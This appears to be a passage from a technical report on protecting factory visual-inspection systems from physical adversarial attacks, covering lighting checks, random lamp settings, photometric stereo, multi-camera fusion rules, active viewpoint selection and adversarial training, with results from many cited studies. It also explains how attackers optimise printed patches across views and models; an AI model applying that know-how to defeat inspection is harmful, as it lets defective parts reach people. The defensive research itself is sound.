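A reference target is a small object with known properties that stays in view in every frame. It might carry a few grey and coloured squares, some fine lines and two position marks. Software measures these and compares them with stored values. If all the grey squares darken, a lamp has probably weakened. A change in one colour suggests a swapped lamp or filter, blurred lines suggest a dirty or altered lens, and shifted marks mean the camera or the target has moved.

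The target covers only a corner of the image, so an attacker can aim a projector at the part without lighting the target. The engraved lens covers described in the previous section would also be hard to detect with the target, because they had little effect until a bright point of light shone through them. Adding a small polished bead to the target would provide such a point. The factory can also run a known master part through the station at irregular intervals to test the area where real parts sit.

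The station can also check for outside light by taking one extra picture with its lamps off. Any light in that picture comes from another source, and its shape may show where that source is. An attacker whose light is synchronised with the camera could switch it off for this exposure, but only if they knew which exposure it was, so the station should vary the order.

These checks are worth having even if nobody attacks, because ordinary changes in lighting and camera position harm inspection models. Baitieva and colleagues measured this on eight anomaly detectors. In one experiment, they digitally altered images from three inspection datasets, adding noise, blur, colour changes, shadows and shifts in perspective. In another, they used AeBAD, a dataset of aircraft-engine blade photographs with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle. The figures are image-level AUROC in percent.

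| Detector | Three datasets, unaltered | With synthetic drift | AeBAD, no drift | AeBAD, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 60.4 | 52.1 |
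| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 54.8 |

PatchCore's image score fell 17.2 points under the synthetic changes and 1.6 under the real ones. The synthetic changes included scattered black and white pixels and warped perspective, which are harsher than anything an ageing lamp would cause, so the 17.2-point loss probably overstates the effect of normal drift. The 1.6-point loss is small partly because PatchCore already scored poorly on the engine blades. GLASS lost 17.1 points under the real changes, so a factory can't assume that its own model will still perform well when conditions change. PatchCore's score for locating defects fell much further under the synthetic changes, from 84.5 to 29.9, which would matter at a station whose rules depend on a defect's size or position.

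Results on MVTec AD 2, an inspection dataset that photographs each product under several lighting conditions, vary just as much. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that MSFlow's score for locating defects was 51.1 percent lower on the mixed-lighting test images than on the standard ones. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found smaller losses with a newer detector. Across three lighting changes, one version lost 0.2 to 6.7 points of image AUROC, and another lost at most 2.5. However, the second version lost up to 9.3 points in locating defects, compared with 4.3 for the first. These differences are noisy because each comparison used only 4 to 12 good images per product and a single training run.

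A factory can test its inspection system on altered images to decide how much change in the reference target should stop the line. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) alters the brightness, contrast, blur and noise of good images but leaves the defective ones clean, to isolate the effect on false rejects. A second version alters both, so it also covers missed defects. The factory would find how much dimming makes either error start to rise, and set the alarm to go off well before that point.

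Baitieva and colleagues also point out that most anomaly detectors could serve as drift alarms themselves. If the scores of good parts rise gradually over a week, something in the station has probably changed. But an attack on an anomaly detector has to push scores down, so the factory should also investigate unusually low scores.

Training can make a model less sensitive to changes in lighting, and *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) proposes adding unevenly lit copies of the training images for this purpose. Relying on training alone would be unwise, because if a lamp fails and the model's results don't change, nobody has a reason to repair the lamp.

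### How light affects a printed pattern

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) measured how well printed adversarial patches keep working when light and position change. They used an indoor scene with household objects such as a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. One patch could lie anywhere in the scene and was meant to suppress every detection, while another had to overlap the object it was hiding. They printed both on ordinary paper with a standard printer and ran the images through YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors.

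In normal light, the overlapping patch reduced the detector's confidence from 0.78 to 0 for the cup and from 0.67 to 0 for the bottle, but only from 0.81 to 0.51 for a potted plant. The team then varied the conditions, mainly using the patch that could be placed anywhere.

With the camera's exposure fixed, darkening the room made little difference to the patch's effect, but brightening the room until pixels saturated made the detector perform as if there were no patch. The patch also failed when the lamp's hue was between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. It still worked when rotated by up to about 40 degrees around two axes, but only up to 20 degrees around the third.

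Dimming also gave weak protection in other tests. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) limited the brightness of the patches themselves and found that a 70 × 70 pixel patch was just as effective with up to 65 percent of its brightness removed. Larger patches remained effective under even stricter limits.

The often repeated figure that lighting changes patch performance by "up to 64%" is easy to misread. It comes from Schack and colleagues, and it compares a real coloured lamp with a digital imitation of one. To test whether software could imitate the lamp, they trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best matched a real photograph. With the patch in view, the detector scored 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is a drop of roughly 64 percent.

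The figure therefore measures how inaccurate a digital test of a physical patch can be, in one scene and at one colour setting. It does not mean that a change of light cuts an attack's success by 64 percent. Here the digital test overstated the patch's danger, but a factory shouldn't assume it always will. Anyone testing a station's lighting has to print the pattern and photograph it there.

### Does fixed lighting help the attacker?

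Everything recommended so far makes the station more predictable, so an attacker can design a printed pattern for almost a single view. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, patch designers usually allow for random changes in rotation, size, brightness, contrast and noise. With a fixed lamp, exposure and fixture, an attacker can ignore most of these changes.

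This objection seems right, but the lighting should still be controlled. Uncontrolled light would allow optical attacks again and harm the model's normal performance, as the drift results show. It is better to block outside light and have the station vary its own light in ways an attacker can't predict. For example, the station could choose at random among ten lamp settings, with different directions or colours, once the part is in place. An attacker who prints a pattern would then have to finalise it before knowing which setting will be used.

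Suppose a pattern works under 4 of the 10 settings. With one randomly chosen setting per part, 40 percent of the attacker's parts get through. If the station draws three different settings and the part must pass under all of them, the chance falls to

$$\frac{4}{10}\times\frac{3}{9}\times\frac{2}{8} \approx 3.3\%$$

The calculation assumes that the attacker can't find a pattern that works under more settings. A knowledgeable attacker would use expectation over transformation to optimise the pattern over all ten settings. How much random choice then hinders the attacker depends on how different the settings are. Ten slightly different brightness levels would add almost no difficulty, whereas opposite lamp directions or widely separated colours change the recorded pattern much more.

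Some evidence suggests that attacks are hard to design for widely varying light. Sayles and colleagues report that their search for a single flicker signal that would work in widely varying room light did not converge. They instead computed a separate signal for each light level and switched between them. A printed pattern can't switch, but its design can vary in far more ways than coloured stripes can, so the result applies only loosely to printed patterns. There appear to be no direct tests of random lighting against printed patterns on inspected parts.

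Variation in lighting and viewpoint also makes inspection harder. In *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) photographed 999 specimens from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings, using four bar lamps, a ring lamp and a turntable. Dinomaly, the best detector they tested on single images, reached an AUROC of 81.3 percent, compared with 99.6 percent on an older dataset with constant lighting. The team measured the 81.3 percent after removing about a quarter of the images of defective specimens, in which a trained detector could not reliably find a defect.

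*Attention Fusion Reverse Distillation for Multi-Lighting Image Anomaly Detection* (2024) compared one detector under six lighting conditions and found that some defects were easy to detect in one and difficult in another. A randomly chosen setting could therefore hide a defect and let the part pass inspection, even with no attacker involved. The station should choose only among settings, or combinations of settings, that reveal every important type of defect.

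Averaging the scores from more lights is not enough on its own. Cao and colleagues found that adding images brought diminishing gains and sometimes made results worse. One detector lost 0.9 points when the number of images per specimen rose from 48 to 72. The extra exposures also take time on the production line.

### Telling ink from surface relief

Images taken under several lights contain information that no single one has. Photometric stereo uses them to work out separately how reflective each point of a surface is and which way it faces. Ink mainly changes the first, and a scratch or dent mainly changes the second. *From Bayesian Sparsity to Gated Recurrent Nets* (2017) gives a common model for one pixel:

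$$o = \rho L n + e$$

The vector o holds the pixel's brightness under each lamp, and each row of L is the direction of one lamp. The unit vector n is the direction the surface faces, and ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters. The last term, e, covers effects left out of the model, such as shadows and mirror-like highlights. Without those effects, and with at least three lamps whose directions don't all lie in one plane, a least-squares fit recovers the product ρn, whose length is ρ and whose direction is n.

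Suppose two lamps light a flat surface from opposite sides, each 45 degrees above it, and the surface scatters a fraction ρ = 0.8 of the light. In this model, the brightness under each lamp is ρ times the cosine of the angle between the lamp's direction and the surface normal.

| Point on the surface | Under lamp A | Under lamp B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and flat, ρ = 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Dark ink on a flat surface, ρ = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
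| Wall of a scratch, tilted 30 degrees towards lamp A, ρ = 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The ink darkens both images by the same factor, whereas the scratch brightens one and darkens the other. Under lamp B alone, the ink and the scratch could look very similar.

A station can use this to give the inspection model a map of surface directions, in which a thin layer of ink largely disappears, so a printed pattern has little effect. It can also look for unexpected changes in reflectance and send any part that has them for a second check. The map does not show stains, burns and other defects that change only the colour, so those need an ordinary image as well, and the model that processes that image remains open to attack.

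Bare metal is the difficult case because the equation assumes a surface that scatters light evenly, while polished metal produces strong highlights, which end up in e. With extra lamps, the software can look for the solution in which the fewest measurements are disturbed, in effect discarding the lamps that caused a highlight at that point. This works only if most of the measurements are clean, and they may not be on a mirror-like seat such as the Bosch needle's.

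An attacker who knows about photometric stereo could emboss or engrave the pattern instead of printing it, since relief shows up in the map of surface directions. Embossing and engraving are harder to do accurately than printing, and may put a precision part out of tolerance. The edges of a thick sticker or a patch of varnish also appear in the map as relief where the part should be smooth.

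## Capturing the part from several views

Moving the camera changes a printed pattern's shape in the image, just as changing the lamps alters its brightness and colour. A station with several cameras, or one that turns the part in front of a single camera, forces an attacker to find a pattern that works from several directions. The added protection depends on the angles between the views, the models that process them and the fusion rule.

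### Why a flat pattern weakens at an angle

When a camera views a flat pattern from an angle θ away from straight on, the recorded width shrinks to roughly cos θ of its full value. A pattern 100 pixels wide when viewed straight on covers about 87 pixels at 30 degrees, 71 at 45 and 50 at 60. The near edge also looks larger than the far edge, and the finest details disappear. A pattern that the attacker computed for the straight-on view therefore depends on an arrangement of colours that the oblique image no longer contains.

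In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on pedestrian detection. They trained an adversarial patch on photographs from one direction to hide people from YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector. They then pasted it digitally into photographs of the same people from six other directions, reshaping it to match each perspective. Each direction had 36 photographs, and the detector found everyone when there was no patch. They also trained a second patch on two directions. The table gives the percentage of people the detector still found.

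| Camera direction | Patch trained at 90° | Patch trained at 90° and 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 71 | 65 |
| 30° | 75 | 72 |
| 60° | 92 | 100 |
| 90° | 39 | 28 |
| 120° | 93 | 96 |
| 150° | 93 | 82 |
| 175° | 83 | 83 |

The first patch hid 61 percent of people at its training angle and 7 to 29 percent at other angles. Adding the 60-degree photographs to the training didn't help the attacker at 60 degrees, where the second patch hid nobody. With so few photographs, small differences between rows aren't reliable, but the drop away from 90 degrees is large.

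The same team's results on Wildtrack, a public set of pedestrian footage from seven cameras, were less reassuring. One patch cut detections by 94 percent in its own view, by 84 percent in another and by about 47 percent in two more. A second camera can thus weaken a pattern a lot or hardly at all, depending on where it stands. (The detector was poor on this footage even without a patch, finding at most 44 percent of people in any view.)

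### How the fusion rule uses the views

Tarchoun and colleagues argue that an attack on a multi-view system is limited by the view in which it works least well. This is true of a station that rejects a part when the model finds a defect in any view, because the attacker must hide the defect in every view that would otherwise reveal it. In *Learning Multi-view Anomaly Detection*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the equivalent rule for anomaly detectors, in which the highest score from any view becomes the part's score.

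A majority vote is easier to attack, because the attacker needs to fool only enough views to win the vote. It is also a poor rule for ordinary inspection, because a part with a scratch that shows in only one of five views would pass even without an attack. Averaging the scores has a similar weakness. If one view scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.1, the average is 0.26, and a station with a threshold of 0.5 passes the part.

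The Bosch station rejects a needle for a seat defect in any view, but for a bent shaft only when at least three of the 18 shaft images show it. Hiding a bend that shows in 12 of those images is still demanding, because the attacker would have to make at least 10 of them look good. If the bend shows in only four, making two look good is enough.

A fourth option is to feed all the views to one model and let it learn how to combine them. A model by He and colleagues divides each view into small windows, finds the most similar windows in the other views, and uses them to adjust its interpretation of the original view. The part's final score is still the highest from any view. On inspection images of 30 products, with a separate model for each product, it reached a part-level AUROC of 94.3 percent, compared with 94.6 for an existing detector that treats each image separately. With one model for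 all products, it scored 89.0, and the best existing detector in the comparison scored 87.1.

These differences are small, and the team did not test the model under attack. Under the any-view rule, the station processes each view separately, so a pattern visible in one view can't affect the result from another. A joint model loses this protection because information passes between the views before the model computes any scores. The stereo camera described earlier shows how serious this can be, since a scratch on one lens corrupted the distance that the system computed from both.

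For serious defects, a factory would do better to keep the any-view rule and use a joint model only to reject additional parts. This produces more false rejects, because every extra view is another chance to mistake a good part for a bad one.

### When several views fail together

It is tempting to multiply the chances. If an attack hides a defect from each of three cameras 30 percent of the time, the chance of beating all three seems to be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. The general formula is

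$$P(F_1, F_2, F_3) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\,P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)$$

F₁ is the event that the attack succeeds in view 1, and P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance that it succeeds in view 2 given that it succeeded in view 1. The simple product is correct only if these events are independent, meaning that success in one view doesn't change the chance of success in the others. If the attack always succeeds in either every view or none, the extra cameras add no protection.

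| Rule for rejecting a part | Views the attacker must fool | Attack success if views are independent | Attack success if views fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect found in any of three views | 3 | 2.7% | 30% |
| Defect found in at least two | 2 | 21.6% | 30% |
| Defect found in all three | 1 | 65.7% | 30% |

Running the same model on every view pushes a station towards the last column, because the model applies the same learned features to each image. A pattern that exploits one of those features will tend to work wherever the feature remains visible. Engineers want a model to recognise a scratch from many angles, but a model trained to do so may respond to an adversarial pattern just as consistently. The attacker can also optimise for all the views at once, using expectation over transformation with the station's camera positions as the range of conditions.

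### The three-camera experiment

Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, tested how often real cameras fail together. They placed three webcams in a row, 70 cm apart, to imitate the front cameras of a self-driving car. Each camera fed its own copy of YOLOv3, a later version of the YOLO detector, and the copies were identical. A monitor displayed the patches at 100, 150 and 200 cm from the middle camera. At those distances, the outer cameras saw the screen from about 35, 25 and 19 degrees off centre. (A figure caption in the paper gives 50, 100 and 150 cm instead, which would make the angles wider.)

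The attackers knew the detector completely. They designed their patches to make it report a person, car, traffic light or stop sign that wasn't there. An attack on a camera succeeded if the detector reported the intended object with a score above 50 percent.

The team compared two ways of designing patches. The older method, ShapeShifter, prepares a patch for the real world by resizing, rotating and skewing a flat image. The new one, Transcender-MC, places the patch on a virtual 3D object and renders it as three side-by-side cameras would see it, so the patch is optimised to work for all three. Each of the four objects was tested with 128 ShapeShifter patches and 224 Transcender-MC patches at three distances, giving 1,536 and 2,688 trials respectively.

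| Result | Older patches | Patches for several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled at least one camera | 51% | 71% |
| Fooled all three cameras | 22% | 33% |
| Expected for all three if the cameras failed independently | about 1% | about 4% |

The last row is calculated from the first, assuming that a patch fools each camera independently with the same probability p. For the older patches, 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.51 gives p ≈ 0.21, so p³ is about 0.01. The measured figure was more than 20 times higher. When an older patch fooled at least one camera, it fooled all three 43 percent of the time.

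The shared detector is probably only part of the explanation. The trials also mix strong and weak patches, which makes the cameras succeed and fail together. The older method's "person" patches fooled all three cameras in 48 percent of trials and its "car" patches in 37 percent, while its "traffic light" and "stop sign" patches never did. This is little reassurance for a factory, because a real attacker would test many patches and use a strong one.

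The relevant row of the table depends on the fusion rule. With the any-view rule, the figures are 22 and 33 percent. If a station instead passed a part whenever one view looked good, they would be 51 and 71 percent, and adding cameras would make the station easier to attack.

In a second test, Răduţoiu and colleagues rendered the patches on virtual objects turned at small random angles and showed those images on the monitor. On a tilted billboard, the older "car" patches fooled all three cameras in 7 percent of trials, down from 37 percent, and the "person" patches in 3 percent, down from 48 percent. The team attributes the drop to the rotation because a flat billboard doesn't bend the patch.

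The patches trained for several cameras did as well or better on the billboard, reaching 7 percent for "car" and 22 percent for "person". On a T-shirt, a shape they had not been trained on, they reached 0.1 and 15 percent. Knowing the shape of the surface seems to help the attacker considerably, and a supplier knows the part's exact shape.

The team concludes that several cameras offer some protection but are not enough on their own. This should hold for inspection too, although the percentages may differ, because making a detector report a car is a different task from hiding a scratch, and a station can place its cameras at much wider angles than 35 degrees.

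### Patterns for every side and several models

Wide viewing angles are less of an obstacle to an attacker who can cover the whole object. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that wraps an entire vehicle and hides it from object detectors (*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*). They optimised it in a driving simulator, using views from all around the vehicle at camera elevations from 0 to 50 degrees and distances from 5 to 40 metres. While optimising it, they randomly blanked out pieces of the pattern so that its effect could not depend on a few small areas.

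The physical test used a 1:18 scale model wrapped in printed film. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50 percent. The success rate was 66 percent against the four detectors used to design the pattern, 73 percent against a group of convolutional networks, and 71 percent against a group of vision transformers, a different type of neural network. In the simulator, the pattern was least effective from the side at a low camera angle, but it lost less effectiveness there than earlier patterns did.

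The result also limits how much protection comes from using a different model for each view. A pattern that Liu and colleagues optimised against one detector transferred poorly to very different ones, so varied models make the attacker's task harder. But a pattern optimised against four dissimilar detectors worked on many others. The attack improved steadily as the number of detectors used to optimise it rose from two to four, and a fifth added very little.

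To choose the four, the team measured how similar the candidates were. For two models a and b, they computed the gradients g_a and g_b, which describe how a small change to the image would affect each model's output, and compared their directions:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\,\lVert g_b \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the same changes affect both models, and a value near 0 or below means that the models have little in common. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN were so similar that combining them helped the attacker little. A factory could compute the same measure on images of its own defective parts and choose models with low similarity for views that cover the same surface.

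Models that work from the same photograph may also fail together even when their tasks differ. Liu and colleagues designed another pattern that disrupted both an object detector and a model that estimates depth from a single image. The detector's average precision fell from 94 to 46 percent, and the depth estimates became badly wrong. A depth map computed from a photograph is therefore no substitute for a sensor that measures depth directly.

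An attacker has less freedom with an inspected part than with a vehicle. If a pattern covered the whole surface, usually an anomaly detector would flag it, as it does a garish sticker, and anyone who picked up the part would notice it.

### Taking a second look from a chosen angle

Fixed cameras always give the attacker the same set of views to optimise for. A movable camera can choose its next position based on the images it has already taken. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two neural networks. The first combines each new image with a running summary of the earlier ones and updates its answer. The second uses the summary to decide where the camera should move next, and is trained to choose the position that will most reduce uncertainty about the answer. The system takes up to four images, and the researchers trained it with patches of random noise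 rather than real attacks.

A system that can choose its own viewpoints was tested on simulated 3D faces, with attackers trying to pass as someone else by wearing a patch that covered 8 percent of the image. Three standard attacks fooled the undefended system at least 99 percent of the time. Combining several randomly chosen views reduced their success rate to between 4 and 8 percent. A fourth attack, built to tolerate changes in viewpoint of up to 15 degrees either way, still succeeded 77 percent of the time against random views. When the system chose its own viewpoints, that figure fell to 7 percent.

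For a factory, the most useful result is that random views defeat patterns that ignore viewpoint but do little against a pattern already designed to allow for it. Choosing the viewpoints helped, and so did training the model to combine images, which cut the fourth attack's success rate to 31 percent even with random camera movements.

The system was less successful in simulated driving scenes with patches on billboards. One attack lowered the detector's average precision from 46.6 to 30.6 percent, and the active system raised it to 39.4 percent, recovering a little over half of the loss.

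The first version planned only one step ahead and tended to return to viewpoints it had already tried. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained its successor by trial and error to plan a sequence of up to 16 looks. In face recognition, attackers who knew the defence passed as someone else in 7 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the first version, and avoided recognition in 14 percent, compared with 22 percent.

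On scanned everyday objects, an attacker who knew the defence succeeded 29 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent against an undefended classifier and 45 percent against the best single-image defence. With simulated cars, one attack cut an undefended detector's average precision from 81 to 28 percent, while the active system's stayed at 83 percent. The defence didn't reduce accuracy in the absence of an attack in any of these tests.

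All of this took place in simulation, where moving a camera takes no time and causes no vibration. In the face tests, Yang and colleagues restricted the camera's movement to prevent it from turning until the patch was out of sight. A factory need not copy this restriction. A robot arm at an inspection station should look for viewpoints that hide the patch, provided that the defect stays visible.

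Taking a second look only when the first result is uncertain saves time, but a successful attack may produce a confident "good". A random sample of confidently passed parts therefore needs a second look as well.

Training offers a cheaper way to cope with awkward angles. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues proposed applying adversarial training to the viewpoint, so that a model learns from the camera positions at which it tends to fail. This should reduce errors from badly placed parts and cameras, but it addresses unusual views of ordinary objects. To resist printed patterns, the model must be trained on those too.

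### What multi-view inspection datasets show

Research on ordinary defects gives a better idea of how much a second view can reveal. For *Real-IAD*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) photographed 30 kinds of product under a ring light, with one camera overhead and four around it at about 45 degrees. The dataset contains about 151,000 images, a third of which show defects. Many defects are visible from only some of the cameras.

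The table below gives the AUROC, in percent, of the seven anomaly detectors the team tested. The first two columns show how well each detector recognises defects in single images, first using only the overhead camera and then all five cameras. The last column shows how well it recognises a defective part from all five images of that part together.

| Detector | Overhead images | Images from all five cameras | Whole part, five views |
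|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.7 | 88.5 | 94.9 |
| DeSTSeg | 89.2 | 86.9 | 94.0 |
| PatchCore | 90.4 | 89.4 | 93.7 |
| PaDiM | 86.6 | 80.3 | 91.2 |
| CFlow | 85.0 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| UniAD | 82.7 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| RD4AD | 87.6 | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 87.6 | 85.4 | 90.8 |

The columns aren't quite comparable, because a part with a defect on its side counts as normal in an overhead image that doesn't show the defect. The first column therefore overstates how well a single camera would protect a factory. The last column better reflects how the whole station performs, and six of the seven detectors had their best results there.

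RD4AD is the exception, scoring 3.4 points lower on whole parts than on single images, possibly because its anomaly scores are not comparable between cameras. If good parts routinely get higher anomaly scores from one side than from above, a rule that takes the highest score will usually pick the one from that side. A station can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each view.

None of these tests included an attack, but they are directly relevant to how many views an attacker must fool. A camera adds protection only for defects that the model can detect in its image. If only one of five cameras can see a scratch, the attacker needs to fool only that view, however good the fusion rule is. The other four cameras are still useful for finding other defects.

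Newer datasets cover more products and sensors. *Real-IAD Variety* (2025) contains 198,950 images of 160 kinds of product, again with several views of each item. *Real-IAD D3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines ordinary images with 3D measurements, so a factory can test detectors that use both before it buys a sensor.

### Placing the cameras

A factory planning an inspection station should choose camera positions according to the defects it needs to catch. For each serious type of defect, it can photograph several defective parts from every candidate position and record which images are enough, on their own, for the model to find the defect. It should aim for at least two such views of each serious defect, taken from well-separated directions. If only one view works, a single successful adversarial pattern could let that defect through.

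Two views of the same surface should be as far apart in angle as possible while still showing the defects. The cameras in the three-camera experiment were at most 35 degrees from the centre, and strong patches often fooled all of them. Two cameras at 45 degrees on opposite sides of a surface are 90 degrees apart, and each still records a flat mark at about 70 percent of its width. At 75 degrees from straight on, a camera records only about a quarter of the width, and a fine scratch may vanish along with the adversarial pattern.

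The cameras need to capture every face of the part, including the one it rests on. Wang and colleagues note that production lines use automatic equipment to flip parts for this purpose, and that parts with hidden areas need additional camera angles. An attacker who knows that no camera captures the underside can hide a defect there without an adversarial pattern.

Views that cover the same surface should use different models where possible. Changing only the training run is unlikely to be enough, so the models should also differ in design. A first check is to compare the models' gradients. A stronger check is to optimise an adversarial pattern against one model and test whether it also fools the other.

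The views differ more if one comes from another type of sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures height, which ink should affect much less. Such a scanner would miss stains and discolouration, as does the map of surface directions from photometric stereo. Wang and colleagues also point out that 3D sensors are expensive, which limits their use. A scanner therefore makes most sense on the few surfaces where a missed crack or dent would be dangerous.

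Unannounced changes of viewpoint can add uncertainty for the attacker, as random lamp settings do, but only if the changes are large. At the Bosch station, starting each needle's rotation at a random angle would put the camera at most 10 degrees from a usual position, because the fixture stops every 20 degrees. The face-recognition attack that survived random views tolerated changes of 15 degrees. Raising or lowering the camera by 30 degrees would change the images much more, and the station could choose among several tested heights after the part is in the fixture.

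## Adversarial training against physical attacks: how it works and what it has achieved

Controlled light and extra views limit what an attacker can put in front of the model, but a pattern that works from every camera will still get through unless the model can resist it. Adversarial training aims to build that resistance by attacking the model throughout training and correcting its wrong answers. It works well against attacks that resemble the ones used in training and much less well against others. The evidence in this section comes from faces, road signs, people and everyday objects, and researchers simulated nearly all the attacks on a computer. The next section covers images of defects.

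### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training images. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. In symbols, the training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

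Here x is a training image, y its correct label, f_θ the model with weights θ, L the loss, and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker picks the most harmful change δ (the inner maximum), and the factory picks the weights that minimize the resulting loss (the outer minimum).

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, give its update rule as

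$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t;\theta))\big)$$

The gradient ∇L shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small step α in the harmful direction, and Proj pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond its budget. (Despite its name, the method climbs the loss here.)

Suppose a training image shows a scratched part with the label "defective". The computer runs the image through the current model, computes the gradient, and uses it to change every pixel by 2 brightness levels. It then repeats the process on the altered image. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four rounds but go no higher. After perhaps seven rounds, the model may classify the part as good with high confidence. The computer then adjusts the weights to move the model's prediction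 for this altered image back towards "defective". At the next training step, it creates a new attack against the updated model, because the old one may no longer work.

Most methods also train on unaltered images to protect performance on them. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, warn that a detector trained too often on patches may treat the patch as part of the object and report objects that aren't there. An inspection model could similarly treat every sticker as a defect and reject good parts that carry a label.

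### Choosing the attack to train on

The choice of S matters most because it determines what the model learns to resist. In the standard version, the attack may change every pixel slightly, typically by 4 or 8 steps out of 255. Such changes are easy to compute but do not resemble a sticker.

Wu and colleagues proposed training on images partly covered by an optimised rectangle instead. The computer slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find the position that increases the loss most, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with a harmful pattern. The rectangle stands in for many physical attacks, since stickers and spectacle frames also cover a limited area with strong colours.

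*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) optimises a patch's position and content together. After each change to the content, the method tests whether moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right would increase the loss, and makes the move that increases it most. A version that needs less computation tests only one random direction.

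In patch training, a patch can hide the feature that determines the correct label, which matters more for inspection than for recognising faces or signs. A road sign is still recognisable when a patch covers a tenth of it, but a scratch might disappear completely. Rao and colleagues kept their patches away from the centre of the image so that the labels stayed correct. A factory would need a similar rule to keep patches off the defect, or it would train the model to report a scratch that the image doesn't show.

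### Occlusion training on faces and road signs

Wu and colleagues compared these forms of training on a classifier that recognised ten people. In one test, they computed a patch meant to make the classifier name a particular person and pasted it at random positions. The table gives the percentage of faces the classifier still recognised. The rectangles used to train both occlusion-trained models covered about 10 percent of the image.

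| Share of image covered | No defence | All-pixel training | Occlusion training, 100 × 50 pixels | Occlusion training, 70 × 70 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3 | 94.2 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 5% | 80.7 | 48.3 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 34.4 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 28.9 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 23.5 | 81.2 | 63.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 |

At 5 and 10 percent cover, all-pixel training was worse than no defence, though another version of it did better at 10 percent, with 53.6 percent accuracy. Occlusion training protected the classifier well against attacks covering up to about one and a half times the area it had trained on. The often quoted result that it still works at 20 percent cover is less certain. Wu and colleagues trained four versions, which differed in the rectangle's shape and in the method of searching for its position, and at 20 percent cover the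 versions' accuracy ranged from 57 to 92 percent without a clear pattern.

The road-sign test used 40 images of stop signs with simulated stickers. The undefended classifier recognised 25 percent of the signs under the strongest attack, and the best all-pixel training raised this to 42.5 percent. The best occlusion training raised it to 90.5 percent, but reduced clean accuracy on a wider set of signs from 98.7 to 92.5 percent. Another version kept 95.8 percent clean accuracy and recognised 84 percent of the attacked stop signs.

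Wu and colleagues simulated every attack on digital images. They argue that real attacks would be weaker, because a pattern must still work after it is printed and seen from different viewpoints. That is reasonable for a road sign, but in an inspection station the camera and the part are both fixed, so a factory should not count on image capture to weaken an attack much.

### Training with moving patches

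Rao and colleagues used a harder test, optimising a separate patch for each image rather than one patch for many. They made as many as 33 attempts per image and counted an error if any attempt succeeded or if the model was wrong without the attack. The patch covered 6.25 percent of the image, and the attack could always optimise its position. They tested small photographs of ten kinds of object (the CIFAR10 dataset) and German road signs, again only digitally. The table gives error rates in percent.

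| Patches in training | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 |
| Random noise, random position | 9.1 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 79.9 |
| Optimised, fixed position | 10.1 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimised, random position | 9.1 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Optimised pattern and position | 8.8 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

Training on patches filled with random noise gave almost no protection on the object photographs, so it is not a substitute for adversarial training. Training with the patch always in one corner left the model vulnerable to patches elsewhere. The best training method cut the error on attacked signs from 98.8 to 10.6 percent, but attacks on the object photographs still succeeded almost half the time.

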